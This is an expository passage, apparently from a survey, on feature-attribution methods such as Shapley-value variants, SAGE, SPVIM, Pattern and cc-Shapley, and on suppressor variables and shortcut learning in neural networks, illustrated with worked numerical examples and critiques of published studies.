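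Sundararajan and Najmi object to the observational form on similar grounds. They require a score of zero for any feature that f never uses, and call this requirement Dummy. They trained a lasso regression on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three, but the observational method also gave credit to the other seven. If one of those seven were a prohibited attribute, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model used it. The observational form is also hard to estimate. A simple approach is to average over the training cases that match the given values. But if every value in a case is unique, the only match is the case itself, and all features get equal credit whatever the model does.

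The argument for the observational form is that the interventional form evaluates the model on impossible inputs, which is also Hooker and Mentch's argument against shuffling. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census records, where the interventional form can combine "never married" with "husband". *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports a related argument by Kjersti Aas and colleagues that interventional values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated.

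*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack that hides a model's use of a sensitive feature such as race. A developer builds a model that decides every real case by that feature, then changes its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs until the feature's interventional Shapley values vanish. The observational form would resist this attack because it never uses those inputs.

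Some researchers concluded that the whole approach is flawed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that dividing up a game's proceeds doesn't match what people want from an explanation, and advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Practice still varies between the observational and interventional forms. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational form standard and omits the interventional one, while Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), notes that SHAP uses the interventional form by default.

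### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right form depends on the purpose. They call interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data". The paper gives three demonstrations, all with linear or logistic models.

The first example uses American health survey data on 25,535 people. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), but they included BMI among the features to explain. Its interventional value was zero, while its observational value was nonzero and the other features received less credit, although the model had not changed. They suggest that this could help detect a model that relies on a sensitive attribute through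 its correlates, but add that a plain correlation analysis could also do so.

In the second demonstration, a logistic regression predicts whether applicants will default on a loan. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because setting a feature to its average changes a linear score by exactly the feature's interventional Shapley value. The result is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form hurt the application, since changing an entry the model doesn't use won't change the prediction.

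The third concerns gene activity in patients with leukaemia. The researchers picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a lasso regression and ranked all the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. When several genes carry similar information, the lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest, and observational values give the dropped ones some credit.

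Training a different model had a similar effect. The elastic net, a regression whose penalty tends to spread weight over correlated features, found more of the genes than the lasso when the researchers used interventional values for both models. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

"True to the data" is a misleading name for the observational form, which uses the correlation among the inputs but not the outcome Y. Its value function is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the model's average output given the known features. Suppose the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.9, the outcome is Y = X₂, and a poor model is f = x₁. The observational values are x₁ − 0.45x₂ for X₁ and 0.45x₂ for X₂, and they would be the same if Y were equal to X₁ or were pure noise. The oracle here is x₂, and its observational values are 0.45x₁ for X₁ and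 x₂ − 0.45x₁ for X₂. Someone who took the poor model's values as facts about the outcome would therefore get the roles of the two features backwards.

The values do describe the outcome if f is the conditional mean f₀, because then E[f₀(X) | X_S] = E[Y | X_S] for every set S. A good approximation to f₀ is enough, because averaging over the unknown features can't increase the mean squared difference between f and f₀. If that difference is small, every v(S) is close to its population counterpart on average. This probably helped in the gene experiment, where the true response and the model were both linear.

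Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, dispute the slogan for much the same reason, which is that observational values describe the model and the data together. They consider the model f = x₁ in two settings. In court, X₁ is whether a defendant has reoffended before and X₂ is race, and the explanation should show that the model doesn't use race. In a hospital, X₁ is a high heart rate, X₂ is obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. They would like obesity to get some credit in the hospital case, because losing weight could lower the heart rate.

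They solve this by splitting each observational value into a direct part and a part that comes through other features. For f = x₁, the direct part of X₂ is 0 and the other part is r·x₂/2. This split would satisfy both the court and the hospital. But the direct part of X₁ is x₁ − r·x₂/2, so the direct parts are not the interventional Shapley values.

The hospital example also relies on obesity being a cause of the high heart rate, which correlation can't establish. If a bank scores applicants by income alone, the price of an applicant's watch gets observational credit just as years of schooling do. (*Causal Shapley Values* deals with this by modelling interventions in the world, which requires knowing how the features cause each other.)

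Ferrara's thesis compares interventional and observational Shapley values in a fairness audit. The audit trains a second model, the inspector, to predict a person's protected group from the Shapley values of the first model's prediction. If the inspector does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. The two forms of Shapley values made almost no difference to the results on four prediction tasks from US census data. For predicting income, the inspector's AUC was 0.736438 with interventional values and 0.736439 with observational ones.

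This is weak evidence that the choice is harmless. Ferrara used linear models for both the predictor and the inspector and compared only one pair of groups, labelled White and Other. For a linear model with normal features, both kinds of Shapley value are weighted sums of the same inputs. A linear inspector can usually undo the weighting, so its AUC would barely change even if the features were strongly correlated. The inspector's coefficients should change, but in the income task they too were almost identical, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. This suggests the software returned nearly the same values both times, which is odd for features as closely related as age and marital status.

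The audits can disagree when the model doesn't use a feature. Suppose that f = x₁, the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.1, and a person's group depends on whether x₂ is positive. The interventional values are x₁ and 0, and an inspector who sees them can guess the group only slightly better than chance. The observational value of X₂ is 0.05x₂, and its sign always reveals the group. An audit of the observational values would therefore report severe unequal treatment, even though the model doesn't use X₂.

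### Scoring predictions against the outcome

So far v(S) has been an output, but it can also be a measure of predictiveness, which depends on the outcome. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define v(S) as the predictiveness of the oracle that has only the features in S. They call the resulting population quantity the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM). Each of the two thermometers gets an SPVIM of 0.5, and these sum to their joint R² of 1.

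Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, start from a trained model f instead. When only the features in S are known, they replace f with its conditional average f_S = E[f(X) | X_S]. They define v(S) as the expected loss of the model's average prediction minus the expected loss of f_S. They call this method SAGE.

SAGE and SPVIM coincide when f is the oracle and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), because the conditional average of the oracle is the oracle for the smaller set of features. The same holds for any loss that is minimized on average by the true probabilities, but not for accuracy. Suppose 40% of patients test positive, and 90% of those patients and 40% of the rest are ill. The most accurate guesses are "ill" after a positive test and "healthy" otherwise.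 Without the test, averaging those guesses gives 40% "ill", which rounds to "healthy". But 60% of all patients are ill, so the best guess is "ill".

SPVIM and SAGE differ when the model is poor. Let Y = X₁ + X₂, where the features are independent with variance 1, and let f = x₁. In units of squared error, SPVIM is 1 for each feature, while SAGE is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. SAGE can also be negative. If f = x₁ but the outcome is independent of X₁, the model does worse than always predicting the average, and the SAGE value of X₁ is −1, while its permutation importance is 0.

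Like the observational form it is based on, SAGE as defined gives credit to features that f doesn't use. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the unknown features independently of the known ones because this is easier, and they acknowledge that it moves the scores closer to the model's mechanism and further from the information in each feature. The table shows how much this choice matters when Y = X₁ + noise, the correlation is 0.9 and f is the oracle, x₁.

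| Measure | X₁ | X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population importance | 0.19 | 0 |
| SPVIM | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| SAGE as defined | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| SAGE with independent draws | 1 | 0 |

Even with a perfect model, then, the version that people actually run doesn't estimate SPVIM when features are correlated.

A model-based score can help find the source of a model's errors. In one experiment, Covert and colleagues trained a model on data from a bank's marketing campaign and then added 1 to the month in every test record, as a faulty data feed might. The month's SAGE value dropped sharply, pointing to the month as the source of the errors. Its SPVIM value would not have changed, because an oracle for the altered records would subtract the 1.

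They also retrained models on thousands of feature subsets from five datasets and checked whether the total importance of the features in a subset predicted the new model's performance. Because the models were retrained, this tests how well a score reflects the population rather than one model. SAGE had a correlation of 0.99 on the bank data and 0.49 on the MNIST digits, but the correlation for permutation importance was never more than 0.003 lower. Scoring each feature by removing it and retraining gave a correlation of −0.45 on MNIST, as expected when neighbouring pixels can replace each other.

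Like marginal contribution importance, SPVIM needs a predictor for every subset of the features. Williamson and Feng avoid this by drawing subsets at random, and show that confidence intervals are still valid if the number of draws is proportional to the sample size. Many draws repeat, because the Shapley weights are largest for very small and very large subsets, of which there are few. For 4,000 intensive care records with 37 features, they needed predictors for only 119 different subsets. Testing whether an importance is zero raises the same problem as before, which they again solve by splitting the sample.

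Williamson and Feng used the intensive care records to predict death in hospital, once with boosted trees and once with neural networks, and compared the two rankings of the features. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 for SPVIM, 0.37 for the average size of the SHAP values, and 0.39 for LIME, which explains each prediction by fitting a simple model around it. They conclude that SHAP and LIME are poor substitutes for a population measure. That seems right, but the low agreement isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP or LIME. SPVIM has one true value per feature, so any disagreement between the trees and the networks is error. But the two models may have used different features, in which case a method that describes each model should rank them differently.

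### Credit for a feature that adds nothing

A feature can have a positive SPVIM without improving the best prediction from the full set. Raskutti and colleagues show this with a chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, in which each variable is the previous one plus independent noise. X₁ and X₂ add no information about Y once X₃ is known.

Let X₁ and each noise term have variance 1. The best prediction from X₁ alone explains 1 unit of the variance of Y, X₂ alone explains 2, and X₃ alone explains 3. A set of features explains as much as its member closest to Y. X₁ therefore adds explained variance only when it comes first in the order. This happens a third of the time, and X₁ then adds 1, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

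| Feature | Population importance | SPVIM | Smallest gain over any subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X₂ | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1 | 11/6 | 1 |

The SPVIM column adds up to 3, all the variance that the features can explain. A researcher who used it to decide which measurements to drop would keep X₁ for no benefit. An SPVIM of zero is more informative. The oracle never gets worse when it gains a feature, so a feature's SPVIM is zero only if it adds nothing to any subset of the other features, including the full set. A Shapley value of a model's output can be zero even when the feature changes the output, because positive and negative changes can cancel.

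The last column shows MinShap, a recent alternative that replaces the average gain with the smallest one. MinShap and population importance identify the same features as important if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. The chain meets this condition, but the two coin flips, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one shows heads, do not. Neither coin adds anything on its own, so MinShap is zero for both, although together they determine the outcome. MinShap would also be zero for a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome by itself and helps only by removing noise from another feature.

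## Features that help prediction without being related to the outcome

A suppressor variable predicts nothing by itself, but the best prediction may require it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case, Example B, in which the outcome Y and the feature X₂ are independent and X₁ = Y − X₂. For example, X₁ could be a recording of a voice with background noise, and X₂ a second recording of the noise alone. The second recording doesn't help predict the voice by itself, but adding it to the first removes the noise, since X₁ + X₂ = Y.

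Suppose Y and X₂ are standard normal. X₁ then has a variance of 2, half from Y and half from X₂. The best prediction from X₁ alone is x₁/2, which explains half the variance of Y. With both features, the oracle is f = x₁ + x₂ and its R² is 1.

| Quantity | X₁ | X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R² of the best prediction from this feature alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Population importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| SPVIM | 0.75 | 0.25 |
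| Weight in the oracle | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |

As before, each feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its term in the model. The value for X₂ is zero only in the first row of the table.

In Example A, the outcome is a class, Y = −1 or Y = 1 with equal probability. X₁ is Y plus normal noise with standard deviation s₁, and X₂ is pure normal noise with standard deviation s₂. The two noises have a correlation of c. The most accurate classifier adds up the features with the weights

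w₁ = α and w₂ = −αc·s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²).

The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. Unless c is zero, X₂ gets a nonzero weight, which can be many times larger in magnitude than that of X₁ if s₁ is much larger than s₂. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights of X₁ and X₂ are 0.70 and −0.71. Although X₂ is unrelated to the class, its weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of X₁, the feature that identifies the class. Including X₂ raises the accuracy from 87% to 97%.

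Haufe and colleagues also describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so the same reading can be high for a 30-year-old and ordinary for an 80-year-old. A good model corrects for this by giving age a negative weight. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from this weight that growing older protects against the disease, or to reject the model because age is unrelated to the disease.

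*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) works through a similar case with numbers. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrates, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes, but it changes what the test result means. A glucose reading of 125 gives an 81% chance of diabetes after 30 grams of carbohydrates and a 3% chance after 60 grams. The observational Shapley values of carbohydrates are therefore negative for patients who ate a lot. Martin and Haufe call this association spurious. It is spurious as a claim about how breakfast affects diabetes, but anyone interpreting the test result needs to know it.

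### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that an attribution method should give a suppressor no importance. People usually assume that a feature marked as important is related to the outcome, so a method should mark only features for which this is true. Under this requirement, now called the statistical association property, a feature may receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the outcome (that is, marginally relevant). An associated feature need not receive importance, because the model may ignore it.

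Many popular methods don't meet this requirement even for linear models. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, studied data with two features, made of a signal, which carries the outcome, and a distractor, which doesn't. The signal appears only in the first feature and the distractor equally in both, so the best weights are 1 and −1. If the distractor were twice as strong in the second feature, the best weights would be 1 and −0.5, even though the signal is the same. The weights therefore mostly reflect the distractor that the model has to cancel. For a linear model, plain gradients and two of their variants, DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, return these weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation multiplies them by the input, which leaves the distractor in the scores.

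*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the score of X₂ in Example A for a longer list of methods. The last column uses the same values of c, s₁ and s₂ as above.

| Method | Score of X₂ | Numerical case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | −αc·s₁/s₂ | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients with baseline x₂′ | −αc·s₁/s₂ × (x₂ − x₂′) | −0.71 × (x₂ − x₂′) |
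| Interventional Shapley value | −αc·s₁/s₂ × x₂ | −0.71 × x₂ |
| Rise in error when the weight of X₂ is set to 0 | α²c²s₁² | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 2α²c²s₁² | 0.51 |
| Pattern, FIRM and M-plots | 0 | 0 |

The paper's formula for integrated gradients squares the feature values, which can't be right for a linear model, because its gradient is constant. Observational Shapley values and LIME also give X₂ importance. So do counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision.

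The three methods in the last row all measure whether a model's outputs vary with the feature in real data, which is the second of the three senses of "use" described earlier. An M-plot shows the average output among real cases with each value of the feature, FIRM measures how much that average varies, and Pattern uses the covariance between the feature and the output. A good model's outputs don't vary with a suppressor because the model has removed the suppressor's influence.

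Wilming and colleagues also count the Shapley value of R² as a success, but only for a shortcut version that uses the full model's weights for every subset of features. SPVIM uses the best predictor for each subset instead, and it gives X₂ a positive score (0.25 in Example B).

### Benchmarks with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues compared methods on generated 8 × 8 pixel images in two classes. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. Any importance a method assigned to the right half was therefore a mistake by their definition. They trained logistic regressions on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and scored each method by its AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets more importance than a randomly chosen pixel without signal.

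At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. Pattern, FIRM and two neural-network versions of Pattern also came close to a perfect AUC. Permutation importance and LIME scored around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, and SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation were in between. Permutation importance and relevance propagation gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal. *EXACT* (2024) reports that attribution methods also highlighted suppressor pixels in XAI-TRIS, a later set of benchmarks that includes nonlinear tasks.

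These results show how often a reader would be wrong to assume that an important pixel is informative. They don't show that permutation importance misdescribed the classifiers, because the classifiers did depend on the upper right corner. Detecting this dependence counts as an error in the benchmark.

A newer experiment is more damaging to the methods because they also seem to have missed differences between the models. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, and the third had no watermark. The first group of networks relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common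 in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

The attribution scores barely reflected this difference. For five methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to its area, while the training version explained at most 3%. A method that describes what a model uses should separate the first group from the second much more clearly, although some importance is reasonable even for networks that had never seen a watermark, because an unfamiliar pattern can disturb their predictions. The scores resembled the output of an edge detector, and the watermark received substantially less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

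### Does a useful score have to ignore suppressors?

Haufe and colleagues argue that attribution methods that describe only the model cannot serve three purposes people have for them: checking models and data for faults, making scientific discoveries, and choosing what to change to get a different outcome. In their view, all three require the statistical association property. They make the same criticism of tests that remove highly scored features and look for a drop in accuracy.

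Their best argument is that a feature's role in the same model can depend on the population. The function f = x₁ + x₂ is the oracle in Example B, where X₂ only removes noise. It is also the oracle when X₁ and X₂ are independent and Y is their sum, so that each feature supplies half of the information. In both populations, the gradient for X₂ is 1 and its permutation importance is 2, so neither score distinguishes the two roles. The distinction matters for debugging because a feature that is associated with the outcome only through an accident of data collection may need to be removed, while removing a suppressor makes predictions worse.

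This doesn't mean X₂ should score zero. If the sensor for X₂ in Example B failed and read 0, as the thermometer did, the model's expected squared error would rise from 0 to 1, and an auditor who saw a score of zero would have had no warning. Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on X₂ wouldn't affect the model's output, but this is true only if the intervention also changes X₁. When the noise itself increases, X₁ falls by the same amount and the output stays the same, but if only the recorded value of X₂ changes, the output changes by as much as X₂ does.

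For scientific discovery, whether a suppressor should count as important depends on what the scientist is looking for. Someone searching for correlates of a disease should ignore suppressors, because a high score for one could waste years of work. Someone deciding what to measure should keep them, since dropping X₂ in Example B halves the R². Population importance, which describes the data rather than a model, gives X₂ a score of 0.5 for this reason. The dispute is therefore partly about whether importance should mean marginal or conditional relevance, and a method can fail the association property while describing the population accurately.

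Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that X₂ is conditionally relevant. In the benchmark paper, they add that features with only this kind of relevance "can be of little interest in practice". This claim is hard to reconcile with the blood pressure example, where a clinic would make worse diagnoses if it stopped recording age.

The property is also a poor guide to interventions. X₁ has it in Example B, but changing X₁ doesn't change Y, because X₁ is an effect of Y, not a cause. Haufe and colleagues accept this and claim only that the property is necessary, which is still too strong. Turning over either of the two fair coins in the earlier example always changes whether exactly one shows heads, but neither coin on its own is associated with that outcome, so a search limited to associated features would miss both.

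Perfect cancellation like this is rare, and the benchmark paper considers it rather irrelevant in practice. If one coin is biased, the other becomes associated with the outcome. The same paper concedes, though, that in images the class may depend only on how pixels relate to each other, which is the coin problem on a larger scale. Martin and Haufe likewise argue that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. (Their example, the product of two coins worth 0 or 1, doesn't quite work, because each coin is associated with the product. It would work with coins worth −1 or 1.)

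Elsewhere in their paper, Haufe and colleagues take a more moderate position. They distinguish a regulator who asks whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a physician who worries about features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to remove inputs that the model doesn't use. They write that no single explanation can serve all three. The developer needs to know that the model depends on X₂. The physician may be better served by the benchmark paper's proposal to report only the features that are both associated with the outcome and important to the model. In Example B, only X₁ meets both conditions, and in the example with the two coins, no feature does.

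### A weight on a protected attribute

The ambiguity matters in practice when the feature is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model with a non-zero weight on such an attribute may exploit it or subtract its influence from another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker differs between them. A model that corrects for this difference needs the patient's sex as an input.

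The same formula can correct a biased test or reproduce biased ratings. Let g be 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else, in equal numbers, and let t be the result of an aptitude test. In the first population, ability Y has the same distribution in both groups, but the test understates members' ability, so T = Y − 0.5g. In the second, test results have the same distribution in both groups, but supervisors rate members too highly, so the recorded outcome is Y = T + 0.5g. The model f = t + 0.5g predicts Y perfectly in both populations.

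| Quantity | Test understates the group | Supervisors favour the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on g | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance of g | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group's average output minus everyone else's | 0 | 1 |
| The same difference if the model is f = t | −1 | 0 |

Deleting the attribute removes the difference between the groups in the second population and creates one in the first. An auditor who sees only the weight can't predict which will happen. Comparing the groups' average outputs distinguishes the two cases here, but it requires data on real applicants as well as the model. The comparison also doesn't show whether the recorded outcomes are fair, and in the second population they aren't. A legal rule may forbid any use of the attribute, even for a correction like the one in the first population.

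### The Pattern approach and its successors

Haufe and other researchers proposed the Pattern method in a 2014 paper on brain imaging, where weights on individual sensors had misled people about which brain regions were active. For a linear model with output ŷ, the score of feature j is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ).

This score is the slope of a regression of the feature on the output, so it measures how much the feature rises on average when the output rises by 1. The usual weight measures how much the output rises when the feature alone rises by 1. In Example B, the output equals Y, and the scores are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂.

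The zero depends on the model having removed the noise completely. Suppose a poor model for Example B is f = x₁. The covariance between X₂ and the output is −1 and the variance of the output is 2, so Pattern gives X₂ a score of −0.5, even though the model doesn't use X₂ and X₂ has no association with the outcome. Pattern also can't distinguish the three models for the two identical thermometers, since both thermometers always score 1. It is a good way to find out what a model's output stands for in the data, but not which inputs the model needs.

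The formula could use the real outcome instead of the model's output. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) reject this for their extension of Pattern because it would explain the task and not the model.

Extending the idea to nonlinear models has been difficult. Kindermans and colleagues developed PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate a pattern for every neuron and pass the patterns backward through the network. These were the two neural-network versions that did well in the linear benchmark, but their maps for single images closely matched the average map for the whole dataset and barely resembled the images themselves. Gjølbye and colleagues note that both methods later showed weaknesses on XAI-TRIS.

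*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) introduced PatternGAM, a method for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. PatternGAM replaces the feature in the formula with the value of its curve, then rescales the curve by fitting it to the outcome on its own. On XAI-TRIS, it located the informative pixels significantly better than popular attribution methods did. The researchers also applied it to hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database to study predictions of death. Slides by Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of feature they found there. The first predicted death by itself, but the full model didn't use it. The second was a classical suppressor. The third was somewhat informative, but its effect in the model was the opposite of its effect alone. The curves correctly show how the model computes its predictions,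 but someone who read them in the ordinary way as facts about mortality would be wrong about all three.

PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, explains one prediction of any model in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the original model's outputs around the chosen input, as LIME does.
2. Apply this linear model to real cases, giving more weight to cases near the input.
3. Regress each feature on the linear model's outputs and use the slopes as scores.

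They demonstrate this with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent normal variables. The outcome is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so it needs x₃ to remove d from the other two features. Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) all give x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gives it almost none. However, x₁ and x₂ are also individually independent of the outcome, like the two coins. PatternLocal still gives them importance, which violates the association property. If it satisfied the property, it would be useless here because it would give no feature any importance.

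The argument that x₃ scores exactly zero holds only if the features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole population, which isn't the case when the weighting is narrow. If the weights in Example B follow a normal curve with standard deviation h around the input, the score of X₂ is 1/(1 + h²) times the score of X₁. That is 1% for h = 10, 50% for h = 1 and 99% for h = 0.1. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the features become almost uncorrelated and the regression can't separate out the noise they share, so it corrects less for suppressors and the scores approach the ordinary weights.

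On the XAI-TRIS images, where the classes differ in the shapes or signs of small block figures, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in most of the nonlinear tasks. The exception was the task in which the figures could move and rotate against correlated noise, where simple edge detectors did as well or better. On brain scans with artificial lesions, which have no sharp outlines, the edge detectors failed, and PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's did. The researchers tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which aren't available for real problems. PatternLocal also needs enough training cases near each input and images that are aligned with each other, as brain scans are.

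Martin and Haufe take another approach with cc-Shapley, which changes the observational Shapley value to measure how informative a feature would be if someone had set the other features to given values, instead of conditioning on them. In Example B, setting X₁ by hand breaks its link with Y and X₂, so X₂ carries no information about Y and gets zero. In the two-coin example, both coins still get credit. In a simulated diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective because blood sugar measurements were already among the features. The cc-Shapley values restored the expected sign.

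The change has two drawbacks. In Example B, the observational values for an input (x₁, x₂) are 3x₁/4 + x₂/2 for X₁ and x₁/4 + x₂/2 for X₂, which add up to the prediction. The cc-Shapley value of X₁ is the same but that of X₂ is 0, so the values leave part of the prediction unexplained. The method also requires knowing which features cause which. Martin and Haufe could use a causal graph from earlier research for the eight proteins in one of their tests. No such graph exists for the pixels of ordinary photographs, where the same pixel may show an ear in one picture and the sky in another.

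## Why a trained network relies on some predictive features and not others

A model can rely on a suppressor that predicts nothing by itself. Networks also ignore features that predict the outcome well. For example, an image classifier may recognise a duck mainly by the water behind it and barely use the bird's shape. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described many known failures of deep networks as symptoms of this one problem, which they called shortcut learning.

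### Features that are easy to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data to vary the two separately. Each case has a label of −1 or 1 and two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Within each class, the two features are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and they varied the shortcut's predictivity between 50% and 90%. To make the input, they multiplied each feature by a scale factor and by its own random direction vector of 100 numbers, then added the two resulting vectors.

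A larger scale factor makes a feature more available but adds no information about the label, so it can't change population importance. When the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. Removing the shortcut lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and removing the core feature lowers it by 5.7. When the shortcut's predictivity is about 78%, its population importance is zero because it adds no information beyond the core feature.

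The networks' reliance on the two features often differed from the best classifier's. Hermann and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 3,200 cases and recorded its decisions for 900 combinations of the features. They scored its reliance from −1 (core feature only) to 1 (shortcut only), then subtracted the best classifier's score to get its excess reliance on the shortcut. When the two features were equally predictive, the network relied more on the one that was more available. With a large enough scale factor, it relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did even when the shortcut was less predictive, and in one example the excess was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger excess. Linear models had little excess, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

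A feature's scale can affect how much a model trained by gradient descent relies on it. Suppose one of two identical thermometers records in half-degrees, so its numbers are twice as large. If both weights start at zero, that thermometer's weight grows twice as fast, and each unit of weight has twice the effect. Training ends with 80% of the prediction depending on that thermometer, or 99% if its numbers are ten times as large. If the features aren't exact copies, a linear model has only one best set of weights, and enough training finds it regardless of scale.

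Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks and concluded that linear networks are unbiased, while ReLU networks always rely more on the more available of two equally predictive features. The result for linear networks depends on the proof's measure of reliance, which is how much the shape of the learned function changes when one rescales a feature. In the limit that the proof considers, the linear network's function is a multiple of a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂, where z is a feature, a its scale and μ its average in the positive class. Rescaling changes only the multiple, so the measure is always zero. Yet the function gives a feature with twice the scale four times the weight, as with the thermometers. For ReLU networks, the bias first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure, so the theorem shows the direction of the bias but little about its size.

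The image experiments are more persuasive. A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, relied too much on a circle with four times the area of a square, even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. Another experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour all made the networks rely more on the bird.

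Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measure the availability of a labelling g of the cases in a real dataset as gᵀKg / (‖g‖²‖K‖), where K is the neural tangent kernel. Availability is high when cases with the same label have similar gradients, which lets the network learn the labelling quickly. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions. In a cleaner test, they added a patch to handwritten digits, and the patch's availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

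Even the best linear predictor for a training population can rely on shortcuts. Lim and colleagues consider a linear network and data in clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other. If each centre is at distance 1 from the origin, its direction gets a weight of π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the cases and σ² is the noise variance. A cluster with 90% of the cases gets 5.2 times the weight of one with 10% when the noise variance is 1, but only 1.09 times when it is 0.01. These are the best linear predictor's weights, so a better optimiser wouldn't remove the preference for the larger cluster.

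### Same population, different reliance

The amount of training data also affects which feature a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus some bits per case for the uncertainty the rule leaves. Suppose a colour rule takes 1,000 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits per case, while a shape rule takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The colour rule gives the shorter description up to 10,000 cases, after which the shape rule does.

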